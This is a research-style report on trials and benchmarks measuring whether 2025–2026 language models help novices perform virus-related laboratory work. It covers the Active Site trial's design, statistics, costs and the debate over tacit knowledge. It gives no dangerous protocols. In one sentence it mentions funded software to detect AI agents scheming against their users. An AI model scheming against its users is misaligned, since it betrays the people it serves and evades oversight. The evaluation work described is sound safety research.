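Between June and August 2025, Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, to attempt tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. About half had only the internet, and the rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, describe the trial as the largest public one of its kind. People with models were no more likely to complete the core tasks than people with only the internet, although models of that generation were already outscoring specialists on written tests.

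### What the trial needed

Active Site wanted to know what novices could do without a teacher, so staff told participants what to produce but not how. Participants had to find a method, pick materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and work out how to use the equipment. They could try each task as often as they liked.

| Need | What Active Site arranged |
|---|---|
| Participants | 153 adults, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks' experience of the main techniques |
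| Time | 39 sessions of four hours each |
| Laboratory | A fully equipped laboratory at biosafety level 2, the second of four levels of containment, with separate spaces for the two groups |
| Materials | Harmless or low-risk stand-ins for dangerous ones |
| Approval | An ethics board and a biosafety committee |
| Training | Laboratory safety, plus four hours on using language models, for both groups |
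| Supervision | Safety officers, present throughout |
| Internet access | Laptops and phones supplied by the study, with some websites blocked |
| Assessment | Scientists who did not know which group a sample came from |
| Publication | A ten-member advisory board, which had to authorise it |

Active Site blocked chatbots and AI search summaries for the internet group, because the comparison would have meant little if that group could also use AI. It also told participants not to study the tasks at home, and blocked email and messaging for both groups so that nobody could ask a biologist for help. In exit surveys, four of the 76 people in the internet group admitted to occasionally using AI, and leaving them out changed none of the conclusions. Others may have used it without admitting it.

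The trial needed several more people to keep the assessors from knowing which group each sample came from. Participants used pseudonyms and marked their samples with a secret code. Two couriers, who had no part in designing the study or analysing the data, collected the samples, and the assessors received them in mixed batches. An independent statistician assigned participants to groups using a public source of random numbers, so that outsiders could check the assignment.

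For safety, Hong and colleagues split the work into separate exercises instead of one continuous process. Participants also didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. These choices made the trial easier to approve but less like an attack, so a novice who completed every task would still have been far from being able to make a weapon.

The advisory board included experts in biosecurity, virology and national security. It advised on the design and considered whether publishing the results would be dangerous. Two of the trial's funders each had a representative on the board. One was the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include companies that supplied the models. Hong and colleagues say the funders had no authority over how the trial was designed or run. The researchers also registered their main outcome in advance and published their analysis code, which helps outsiders check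 for bias.

Even so, the team had to change some rules. So many people failed the warm-up task that on the second day the team relaxed the standard for moving on. After the trial, it cut the pass mark for one core task to a fifth of the original level because it had given participants too little material to reach the original mark. The team made this change before learning who was in which group, so it could not have chosen a mark to favour one group.

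### What the participants achieved

The main outcome was success at all three core tasks. Five of the 76 people with only the internet succeeded, as did four of the 77 people with language models.

| Task | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
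| Measuring genetic material (extension) | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The P value for the main outcome was 0.759. If models made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to them about three times in four. There were so few successes that two more among people with models would have given their group the higher success rate. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62 times the internet group's success rate, so models could have either cut the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubled it.

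None of the differences on single tasks was statistically significant either. Growing cells came closest (P = 0.059), and people with models succeeded at it about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80 per cent of those with models succeeded at this task, compared with 63 per cent of those without, a significant difference (P = 0.025). This suggests that models helped, but the researchers tested several tasks without correcting for the number of tests.

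Hong and colleagues then pooled the results of all five tasks, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that people with a model would be about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind as people without one, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The same analysis gives a ratio of 1.32 for the core sequence, even though fewer people with models than without completed it. The estimate is higher than the raw result because it also draws on the other tasks, and the group with models did better on most of those. The pooled figure deserves less weight if pipetting results are a poor guide to virus production.

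People with models also got further before they failed. The researchers divided the work into 22 steps, and at 21 of them a larger share of the group with models completed the step. These results are not independent evidence, because anyone who reaches a late step also counts at every earlier one. A separate analysis of how far each person got put the probability that models helped at between 81 and 96 per cent, depending on the task.

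These laboratory results differ greatly from those of on-screen tests. Zhang and colleagues found that novices with models had 4.16 times the odds of answering correctly on screen compared with novices without them. The equivalent odds ratio for completing Active Site's core laboratory sequence was 0.78.

Novices may have used the models badly. They sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40 per cent never uploaded an image. Doing so could have helped them work out why an experiment had gone wrong. People who used the models more were not clearly better at growing cells, the only task with enough successes to check this. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that one would have helped.

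Individual ability seems to have mattered greatly. In the internet group, 18 per cent assembled the DNA and 12 per cent produced the virus. If these successes had been unrelated, one or two people would have done both, but at least five did. People who scored higher on a test of non-verbal reasoning were more likely to succeed at growing cells, while prior experience of biology or language models made no clear difference. An average over 77 novices can therefore hide what the most able of them could do.

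### Why 153 people were too few

Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Hong and colleagues aimed for 90 per cent. From pilot work and simulations, they expected 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the group with models to complete the core sequence. The number of people needed in each group is roughly:

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

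The expected success rate is p₁ without a model and p₂ with one. The 1.645 comes from using a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level, which checks only for an improvement and has a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. The 1.282 comes from the 90 per cent power. With the planners' figures, the formula gives 8.57 × (0.153 + 0.241) ÷ 0.0467, or about 72. A slightly more exact version gives 75, which Hong and colleagues used. They aimed for 160 participants in total to allow for dropouts.

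If models instead doubled the success rate that the internet group actually achieved, from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent, the formula would give 8.57 × (0.062 + 0.115) ÷ 0.00436, or about 350 people per group. The required sample is much larger because the formula divides by the square of the gap between the groups, which is now 6.6 percentage points rather than 21.6. A trial with 700 people would be more than four times the size of Active Site's, which cost $1.9 million according to METR (2026).

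Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling, so it would probably have missed a moderate benefit. It did rule out the 40 per cent success rate that the planners had expected with models, since a 95 per cent interval for that rate extends only to about 13 per cent.

The planners made their largest error in estimating how many people could assemble DNA. They assumed that 58.5 per cent of the internet group would succeed, but 18 per cent did. They also assumed that 42 per cent would produce the virus, but 12 per cent did. Hong and colleagues suggest that future trials use larger pilots to estimate these rates, or give novices more time.

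### What forecasters expected

Others shared the planners' optimism. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 people after the trial had begun but before anyone knew the results. The group consisted of 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The last column below gives the result of the more exact formula for each pair of expectations.

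| Source of the expectation | Internet only | With models | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trial's planners | 18.8% | 40.4% | 75 |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | About 120 |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% | About 280 |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% | About 390 |
| A doubling of the observed rate | 6.6% | 13.2% | About 350 |

Superforecasters came closest, although they too expected models to double the success rate. Virologists overestimated the novices most, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the skills were to learn. Only 17 virologists took part, so the difference between the groups could partly be due to chance. The survey came too late to affect the design, but every group's forecasts implied that the trial should be larger than planned, so a similar survey before recruitment might be worthwhile.

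Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters how likely humans were to cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that led to at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Of the 65 people who answered again after seeing the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. When the forecasters imagined a future trial in which 25 per cent of people with models succeeded and 5 per cent of those without did, their median estimate was 0.7 per cent. So they thought a fivefold increase in laboratory success would roughly double the risk, presumably because an attacker faces many other obstacles.

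They did not expect such a result soon. Their median forecast for the group with models was 7 per cent if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11 per cent in 2030. These forecasts may be too low, because a later study found that the 2025 models had made mistakes that newer ones avoid.

### How much of the failure came from bad advice

Assembling DNA was the only task on which people with models did worse than the internet group. The original analysis seemed to show that the people with models knew what to do but lacked the practical skill. Of the 77 people with models, 60 requested materials for the task. Hong and colleagues recorded that 56 of those 60 requested the right ones, but only 12 succeeded at the task.

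In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers at SecureBio and RAND, published a different explanation in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models, and found that many people had requested the right materials along with others, then used the wrong ones. In their last attempt, 27 participants used a wrong combination of materials, and four more had the right materials but used the wrong method.

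That left 29 people with an approach that could have worked. Of the 77 people, 17 never requested materials, 31 used an approach that was bound to fail, 17 had a workable approach but failed, and 12 succeeded. The success rate among those who reached the bench with the right materials was 21 per cent on the original coding and 41 per cent on the new coding.

Rodriguez and colleagues treat 41 per cent as an upper estimate of how often novices can do the practical part. The people who found a workable approach may also have been the most capable, so the others might have done worse even with good advice. Some may have ignored correct advice or described the problem badly. Still, choosing the materials and method was a problem a person could solve on a computer, and in the transcripts, models often got it wrong. Wrong advice therefore explains part of the failure, but not all of it, because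 17 people failed even with a workable approach.

The reanalysis also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly written prompts much better than the 2025 models did. If so, the trial's result is already out of date for this task. Nobody can yet say by how much, because better advice helps only if novices follow it and can do the rest of the work.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

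Some people had interpreted the trial as confirmation that the need for tacit knowledge protects the public from amateur attackers. If they are right, high scores on written tests are much less alarming than they seem.

Brent and McKelvey consider this false comfort. They point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who taught himself complex chemical work and built a bomb. From this and other cases, they list what a person needs for a technical project, and they argue that models can put those things into words. They then show three models from 2024 giving guidance that they judge accurate on a demanding laboratory task.

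The bomb-maker shows that an amateur can do difficult technical work alone. But he worked in chemistry, where materials don't die or become overgrown by contaminants, and he is one success picked out from an unknown number of failures. Active Site's participants used newer models than the ones in the conversations, and they often came away with the wrong answer.

The opposing case comes from the history of weapons programmes. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, describes a Soviet weapon that one institute designed and another site had to produce. Although the second site received detailed instructions and samples, production took five years and required a visit from the original scientists and long experimentation to adapt the method to local conditions. She argues that tacit knowledge belongs to teams and organisations as well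 as individuals, so no single person has all of it. It is especially hard to build up in a secret programme, because hiding from the authorities interferes with learning.

Her example shows how much written instructions can leave out, even for professionals. However, it concerns industrial-scale production, and a small group might attempt something much simpler. Her other main argument is that novices can't tell when an AI model is wrong because they lack the knowledge to check it. The reanalysis of the DNA task supports this, although the problem becomes less serious as models make fewer mistakes.

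In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock, Mak and their SecureBio colleagues rank laboratory skills by how long they take to learn. They think a novice can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without, and can learn to follow a procedure reliably and recognise common failures in weeks to months. By their estimate, learning to adapt a method to local conditions takes months to years, and learning to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented takes years. In their view, the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills, so it is a mistake to rely on inexperience as a safeguard.

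This ranking fits the trial fairly well. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells within eight weeks without a teacher, although many people regard this as a skill that passes from mentor to student. Hong and colleagues describe the success rate as much higher than anticipated, although their own sample-size calculation had assumed 53 per cent, close to the 55 per cent they observed. The participants had much more trouble with tasks that required choosing materials and planning several stages.

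Jia and colleagues are less convincing when they point to the 131,500 biology degrees awarded in the United States in 2022. Those graduates had years of teaching, while an attacker working in secret might have none. The trial also can't test their most important claim, that basic skills are enough for a dangerous result, because its organisers rightly excluded anything dangerous.

In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera gives more weight to skills of the hand and eye, such as noticing that a solution looks slightly wrong. She compares biology to plumbing or surgery, which people learn as apprentices. Her main historical example is the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had an estimated $1 billion and a team of specialists but harmed nobody when it tried to spread a biological agent from a rooftop. A reader who has worked with DNA replied that she exaggerates how delicate most of the work is and that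 the cult was unusually incompetent. Both could be right about the cult, because many of its errors came from poor judgement, which takes longer to correct than clumsiness.

The disagreement is therefore more about which skills an attacker needs than about whether models can teach them. Olvera, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and SecureBio all want evidence from people doing real work. Active Site's trial suggests that novices can learn some manual skills quickly, but that models in 2025 were not yet reliable guides to what those skills should be used for. The trial provides no evidence about the later stages of a weapons programme, which are the basis for much of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument.

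### A small pilot at Los Alamos

Before Active Site published its results, a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, ran the same kind of study with only ten people. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*) recruited staff who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five could use the internet, and the other five could use both the internet and OpenAI's o1 model. Each had about three days to complete a common, harmless procedure, and could start again if they failed.

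On the first attempt, one person in the internet group and three in the group with the model completed the procedure. After the second attempt, the totals were three and four. If the model had made no difference, a final result at least this favourable to it would have occurred by chance half the time. The team had also defined success more strictly, as finding the intended product in a final laboratory test. By that standard, its table of results shows two successes without the model and three with it.

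Experts gave hints to anyone who got stuck. This let the researchers observe every participant further into the work, but it made the groups harder to compare, because a hint to someone in the internet group may have provided the same help the model would have.

By watching the sessions, Romero-Severson and colleagues learned things that a count of successes and failures would have missed. In early sessions, a version of ChatGPT with voice and video repeatedly gave instructions to press a red button on equipment that had none. People found the voice and video distracting and went back to text. With o1, the false instructions seemed to stop, but the answers were so long that reading them slowed people down.

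The team concluded that formal hypothesis tests make no sense for uplift studies, because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation and the outcomes are too hard to measure. It recommended keeping detailed records of where people go wrong and how they use the model. It also suggested splitting a task into segments that people can attempt even if they failed the previous one, so that a single early mistake doesn't end the experiment.

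The paper's case for better description is strong. Rodriguez and colleagues could reanalyse Active Site's trial only because participants had kept notebooks and the researchers had saved the participants' conversations. Its case against hypothesis tests is weaker. Differences between people are a reason to recruit more participants and assign them at random, which spreads able and motivated people across both groups. Without such a comparison, an observer may see a model help someone who would have succeeded without it.

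The team's rule for choosing the number of participants is also hard to defend. The team suggests dividing one by the probability that an attacker would give up on the model after a recent failure, so a 1 per cent chance of giving up means recruiting about 100 people to use the model. But an attacker's persistence has no obvious connection to the share of novices that a model can help. And if a model helps only one novice in 100 succeed, a group of 100 has a 37 per cent chance of containing no such person.

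Romero-Severson and colleagues also recommend a task that almost nobody can complete without AI, so that there is room for improvement. This works only if a reasonable number of people succeed with the model's help. If nobody succeeds without a model and 10 per cent succeed with one, about 80 people in each group are enough for a 90 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Active Site used such a task and found almost no successes in either group. A result like that shows that the model did not overcome the difficulty, but researchers can't tell a slightly useful model from a useless one unless they also record partial progress.

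### Guidance for later trials

Researchers have started to set standards for these trials. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) adapts practices from medicine, psychology, economics and software engineering into 33 guidelines. One is to keep the same version of the model throughout the trial. Active Site instead gave participants new models as companies released them, which is closer to real use but makes it harder to tell which model the results apply to.

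The guidelines also call for a significance level of 0.005 for new causal claims, ten times stricter than the usual 0.05. With Active Site's one-sided test, detecting a doubling would then take about 600 people per group instead of about 350. The stricter level would reduce false alarms but make a real danger easier to miss, which may be the worse error, as OpenAI argued about its own trial in 2024. A company could also run a trial too small to meet the stricter standard and truthfully announce that it had found no significant uplift.

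Researchers can avoid much of that problem by reporting the range of effects that fit the data, as the guidelines also recommend. McCaslin and colleagues similarly advise researchers to state what a small study has the power to show. Active Site followed this advice in its summary for general readers, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, warning that one or two lucky participants could have swung the main result.

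McCaslin and colleagues also warn that participants may share information with each other, and that payment can strongly affect how hard they try. Active Site paid participants by the hour, with a bonus for completing the protocol. An attacker might be more determined than a paid student, or might give up sooner without a wage and a well-stocked laboratory.

A trial can understate what a model makes possible if its users are inexperienced or if it runs before other people have built tools that make the model more useful. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the Active Site trial, points out in his post for METR that building such tools may take months. Hong and colleagues therefore caution against treating their result as a worst case. They suggest giving participants more training in later trials, although that would make them less like ordinary novices.

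To get more from each trial, Romero-Severson and colleagues propose running a few large ones, finding the exact points at which a model helps or misleads people, and turning those points into simulated tests for later models. The DNA task suggests this could work. Once Rodriguez and colleagues had found where the 2025 models went wrong, they could check whether 2026 models made the same mistakes without running another laboratory trial with 153 people.

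## What the tests cost in money, staff and time

To compare newer models with those in Active Site's trial, Rodriguez and colleagues used notebooks and conversations that Active Site had already paid to collect. The trial cost $1.9 million in total, according to Luca Righetti's post for METR. Few other totals are public. Righetti also gives $2.9 million for LAB-Bench and estimates $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test, and Li and colleagues say WMDP cost over $200,000.

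Testing human experts costs much less. Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* describes a $37,000 grant in March 2025 to measure how virologists do on the Virology Capabilities Test when they work together instead of alone.

| Work | Amount | What kind of figure it is | Scale, staff and time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active Site's laboratory trial | $1.9 million | Total given by METR, with no breakdown | Four people for over a year; 153 participants for eight weeks |
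| LAB-Bench | $2.9 million | Total given by METR; matches a grant for several benchmarks | Two-year grant |
| Virology Capabilities Test | $0.4 million | Estimate by METR | 322 questions with original images |
| WMDP | Over $200,000 | Stated by Li and colleagues; covers biology, chemistry and cybersecurity | 4,157 questions, each checked by at least two experts |
| Group score on the Virology Capabilities Test | $37,000 | Grant from Open Philanthropy | One group study |
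| Expert scores for *ABC-Bench* | $6,800 | Calculated from pay of $200 per scored submission | 175 hours of expert work |
| Fine-tuning gpt-oss for the worst case | Seven figures, for computing only | Assumption by Wallace and colleagues about an attacker's budget | OpenAI's own spending is not public |

The figure for LAB-Bench is probably too high. It matches a $2,946,250 grant to FutureHouse, the non-profit that wrote LAB-Bench, but Open Philanthropy's *FutureHouse Benchmarks for Biology Research and Development* describes two years of support for "benchmarks", in the plural. Good Ventures' *FutureHouse — Benchmarks for Biology Research and Development* dates the award to March 2024, only four months before LAB-Bench came out, so much of the money probably went to other work.

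The $200,000 figure for WMDP may be too low. Li and colleagues don't say whether it includes salaries for any of the paper's roughly 50 authors, who come from 21 institutions. If the figure is complete, WMDP cost roughly $50 a question, compared with about $1,240 for the Virology Capabilities Test. Some of that difference must come from the type of question, since WMDP uses four-option questions and the virology test needed original photographs and microscope images.

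### What $12,400 per participant includes

Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 for each of its 153 participants. It scheduled 39 four-hour sessions per person, which is 156 hours each and about 23,900 hours in total, so the trial cost about $80 per scheduled hour. Hong and colleagues report that participants attended 37 sessions on average, or about 22,600 hours in total. OpenAI's 2024 paper-based trial gave 100 people five hours each, or at most 500 hours in total.

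Active Site's later job adverts give some idea of how much of the money went to participants. *Research Protocol Technician*, an advert for a new round of laboratory work in autumn 2026, offers $26.25 an hour and a bonus of $230 to $2,400, the same as Active Site offered for a summer round. If it had paid those rates in 2025, participants would have received between $0.63 million and $0.96 million, a third to a half of the total.

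Staff pay is harder to estimate. Active Site has advertised for a full-time research associate at $65,000 to $80,000 a year to run pilot experiments, evaluate samples and help with the trials. Four people on that salary would cost $260,000 to $320,000 a year before taxes and benefits. The people who led the trial probably earned more, and more than four people were involved, since ten of the paper's 12 authors worked at Active Site. On these rough assumptions, between $0.6 million and $1 million would remain for everything else, including the laboratory, materials, equipment and safety officers.

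One more participant should cost noticeably less than the $12,400 average, as long as there is a free bench. At the 2026 rates, someone who attended every session would earn between about $4,300 and $6,500. They would also use materials and some staff time, but Active Site would not have to design the tasks again, repeat the pilot work or seek ethics approval from scratch.

Once the laboratory is full, adding one more participant can cost far more than the average cost per participant. Active Site already ran morning and afternoon shifts and kept its two groups in separate spaces. To take many more people, it would have to rent another laboratory or run another eight-week round.

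A trial able to detect a doubling of the internet group's success rate would need about 700 people. At $12,400 each, it would cost $8.7 million. If the 547 additional people cost only their pay, the whole trial would cost between $4.3 million and $5.5 million. That estimate is too low because they would also need materials, space and supervision, so the real cost would probably fall between the two estimates. Using the same laboratory, Active Site would need five rounds, or 40 weeks of sessions, to fit everyone in.

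### What the next model costs

Most of the money spent on a benchmark goes on writing and checking the questions, which has to happen only once, so the cost per model falls as developers use it on new models. Suppose a benchmark costs $400,000 to write and $4,000 to run on each model. The total cost per model is $84,000 if developers use it on five models and $12,000 if they use it on 50.

The benchmark therefore has to last. Once it is saturated, its owners have to pay for harder questions and can no longer spread the cost of the old ones over more models. Reruns can also be expensive if the model does a lot of computing before it answers, as the SecureBio essay on the hierarchy of evidence warns. Paying specialists to grade free-text answers, as in the bacterial benchmark's pilot, costs more still, and they have to grade a new set for every model.

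Righetti says that most of a trial's costs are fixed and that giving participants another model is straightforward once they have been recruited. Active Site added GPT-5 with 12 sessions left and Claude Opus 4.1 with five left. The extra cost was presumably small, but the additions yielded little information because participants could switch freely between old and new models.

To measure a new model separately, researchers need another group of participants. A group of 77, the size of the one that had access to models in 2025, would earn between $330,000 and $500,000 at the 2026 rates. Comparing two models therefore raises costs that would stay fixed if researchers only added a model for the same people to use. Testing both models in one trial saves some money because both can be compared with the same internet-only group, so the trial needs three groups instead of the four needed for two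 separate trials.

Participants who have spent eight weeks in a laboratory are no longer novices, so researchers have to recruit new ones for the next trial. Active Site screened applicants for its summer round with a 15-minute call, but for its autumn 2026 round it asked them to come in for a one-hour interview. Interviewing 153 people for an hour each would take one staff member about four working weeks, not counting the applicants who were turned down.

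Later trials can reuse some of what the first one paid for. Active Site already has task designs, approval procedures and published analysis code, and its staff know what went wrong. It also has records of how novices perform with only the internet. Those records should stay useful longer than the results for any particular model, but a later trial can't simply reuse the old control group, because the participants, the tasks and the internet may all have changed.

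Active Site expects a rich dataset from a new study of novices in 2026, according to MATS's *Active Site*, a description of research projects for fellows. One proposed project would use such data to build a simulated laboratory that could quickly test each new model. Another would estimate how past participants might have done with a different model. Either could make repeat tests much cheaper, but Active Site would still have to pay for real trials to check the predictions.

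### Is money or talent the main obstacle?

Jasper Götting, who wrote the SecureBio essay, estimates that developing a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, while a well-powered trial costs millions. Götting calls this difference a "cost cliff" and expects researchers to repeat large trials perhaps once a year. Righetti thinks people overestimate the problem of cost. In the METR post, Righetti says the Active Site trial cost a similar amount to leading biology benchmarks, and argues that the main barrier is a shortage of talented people, especially in operations.

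Both know the other side's work well. Götting served on the three-person committee that decided which participants had attended enough of Active Site's sessions, and urges people to fund its next trials. Righetti helped to run the trial and would like Active Site to find good staff. But each has some interest in the answer, since SecureBio writes benchmarks and Righetti is arguing for more trials like the one they helped to run.

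Götting's argument about price is the stronger one. The costs of the Virology Capabilities Test and WMDP both fall within the range given in the essay. The LAB-Bench figure is the only public one that makes a benchmark look as expensive as a trial, and it probably includes other benchmarks. The Active Site trial was cheap partly because it was small. Götting considers it the only uplift study so far that was large enough to count, but it would probably have missed a moderate benefit. A trial with 700 people would cost at least ten times as much as the Virology Capabilities Test.

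Righetti's partial answer to this is that the fair comparison is cost per year of useful life, because models beat most benchmarks within months. The strength of this argument depends on the benchmark. If LAB-Bench really cost $2.9 million, it would have had to stay useful for about 18 months to cost no more per year than an annual Active Site trial. Its replacement appeared in less than two years, so the two would be fairly close in yearly cost. The virology test would have been as expensive as an annual trial only if it had become useless in about two and a half months.

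For rule-outs, which are Righetti's main concern, the virology test stopped being useful almost at once, because OpenAI's o3 already outscored 94 per cent of expert virologists on questions in their own specialities. Götting also wants to compare each model with earlier ones, and developers can still use the test for that after models have outscored the experts. Trials go out of date too. Newer models have already overtaken the result on the DNA task, so part of what the $1.9 million bought stayed current for little more than a year.

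Righetti's argument about staff is stronger than the one about price. Four people had to concentrate on the trial for over a year, although the laboratory sessions took only eight weeks. They had to design and pilot tasks that nobody had used in this way before, get approval and find 153 people who were free for the whole period. Righetti thinks later teams could move faster, but expects new problems, such as how to search hundreds of pages of conversation for wrong advice from a model. More money alone can't solve these problems, because very few people have run such a trial.

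Still, the shortage of staff is partly due to a lack of money. Doubling the salaries of four research associates would add $260,000 to $320,000 a year, or about 15 per cent of what the trial cost. Better pay might attract people from biotechnology companies or clinical trials, who already know how to recruit participants, track samples and keep assessors from learning who is in which group. Steady funding may matter even more, because a team that has money for only one trial may break up when it ends, and its combined experience would then be lost. In its summary of the results, Active Site similarly calls for sustained commitment and resources so that researchers can repeat large trials.

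The two views are compatible because Götting describes what a trial costs and Righetti describes what stops people from running more of them. A university group or small developer may be unable to afford $1.9 million, so money is the first obstacle. The largest AI companies could easily pay for several such trials a year, but they would then face the problem Righetti describes, because there are not several experienced teams to hire. The evidence for this shortage is thin, as it comes mostly from one person's experience of one trial, but it is consistent with how few large trials anyone has run.

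### Who pays

AI developers pay for some of the public work through the Frontier Model Forum, which funded the Active Site trial together with Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics. The David and Lucile Packard Foundation also contributed. Nobody has published how much each funder gave.

The Forum also manages a fund for outside research. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* lists its contributors as Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, the Packard Foundation, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The fund helped pay for the Virology Capabilities Test and the bacterial benchmark. It has raised over $10 million since October 2023, enough for about five trials the size of Active Site's.

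The AI Safety Fund's call for proposals, *AISF Biosecurity RFP*, offered $350,000 to $600,000 for each of eight to ten planned projects across biosecurity and cybersecurity. That is enough to write a benchmark, judging by the estimate for the virology test, but not to run a large laboratory trial. In December 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* named 11 recipients of more than $5 million in total. Only part of that money went to biology, since the projects also include software to detect AI agents scheming against their users.

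Foundations also pay for testing directly. Besides its grants for FutureHouse's benchmarks and the group study of virologists, Open Philanthropy recommended $18,550 for a public dashboard of models' scores on biology tests and $4 million over three years for SecureBio's general work. General support lets an organisation keep its specialists between projects, but it also gives a few funders a large say in which tests exist. If one of them loses interest, several tests could stop at once.

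Governments also run or host tests of language models, but it is harder to say how much they spend on them. The UK government's AI Security Institute runs its own studies of novices. In the United States, the government's Los Alamos laboratory hosted the ten-person pilot by Romero-Severson and colleagues, which would have cost far less than Active Site's trial.

Much larger sums are going into biosecurity more generally. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) announced up to £300 million for a British laboratory that will use AI to protect the country against biological threats. According to Stan's *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), the government will provide £100 million of this in cash, and OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in credits and access to models. Credits could not pay participants or buy materials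 for tests. The government's £100 million could pay for dozens of trials like Active Site's, but testing models is not part of the laboratory's announced purpose.

### Costs that remain private

The published figures leave out most of what developers spend. Anthropic has not said what it paid the experts who red-teamed its model in 2023, how much time its own staff put in, or what its planning trial with Claude Opus 4 cost. OpenAI described the security and staffing of its GPT-4 trial but did not give a total cost, and it has not said how much computing power its fine-tuning study used.

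Even the $1.9 million for Active Site's trial may not cover all the work that went into it. Hong and colleagues thank 15 people at six AI companies for help with design and operations, as well as staff at SecureBio, RAND and Johns Hopkins University. If employers paid for these people's time, the trial took more labour than its budget covered, and a group without the same contacts would have to pay for that help or do without it.

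Ho and Berg's complaint that companies withhold harmless details also applies to costs. Publishing staff numbers and computing bills would show whether a developer had seriously tried to find danger or had spent a few days running old question sets. It would also help governments budget for their own tests.

Classified work is the largest unknown, because outsiders can't see how many people do it or what it costs. It needs secure buildings, secure computers and specialists with security clearances, so it may well cost more per hour than the public tests.

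## Why the full set cannot be run on every new model

More money would pay for more participants and a second laboratory, but it would not shorten the time cells need to grow or novices need to practice. Developers typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model's training and the planned release, according to Luca Righetti's post for METR. Four new leading models came out during Active Site's eight weeks of laboratory sessions. The results followed in early 2026, about half a year after the last session.

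### The release calendar in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI released six sets of top models between 9 June, when Anthropic published *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), and 17 November, when OpenAI published its safety report on GPT-6.2. The table leaves out their other releases, such as Claude Opus 5.5.

| Date of release or safety report | Company | Models | Days since the company's previous entry |
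|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | – |
| 9 July | OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | – |
| 1 September | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | 84 |
| 3 September | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 56 |
| 9 November | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | 69 |
| 17 November | OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | 75 |

If Active Site had started an eight-week trial on the date of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), its participants would have finished on 3 September, the date on OpenAI's report for GPT-6 Astra. Running six trials of that size one after another in the same laboratory would have required 918 novices and 48 weeks of sessions, while the six releases came out over 23 weeks.

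A developer can gain some time by testing an unfinished version while training continues, as OpenAI did when it fine-tuned a late checkpoint of gpt-oss. But the tested version then differs from the one people will use. The difference can be large, at least for refusals. In the three weeks before it released GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI completely changed the model's refusals on one set of dangerous requests.

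Releasing a model in stages also gives testers more time. On 26 June OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners, at the US government's request, and said it would keep testing during this preview. The full safety report followed 13 days later. Thirteen days is long enough to run question sets and have experts probe the model, but a novice in Active Site's trial would have been less than a quarter of the way through.

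### Eight days with GPT-5.5

SecureBio had access to two pre-release checkpoints of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, which included six weekdays. It ran the later checkpoint through its question sets and agent tasks. Three of its staff, who had doctorates and a combined 36 years of laboratory experience, spent a total of about 22 hours questioning the two checkpoints. In 2023, Anthropic had advised testers to plan for at least 100 hours in each subject.

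SecureBio had enough time to get clear results on the question sets. The later checkpoint scored 52.0 per cent on the Virology Capabilities Test, the highest score SecureBio had measured, and outscored every expert who had taken the test. On three other sets, it outscored all the experts except one person who had answered only two questions. SecureBio repeated the virology test at least ten times, so chance had little effect on the average.

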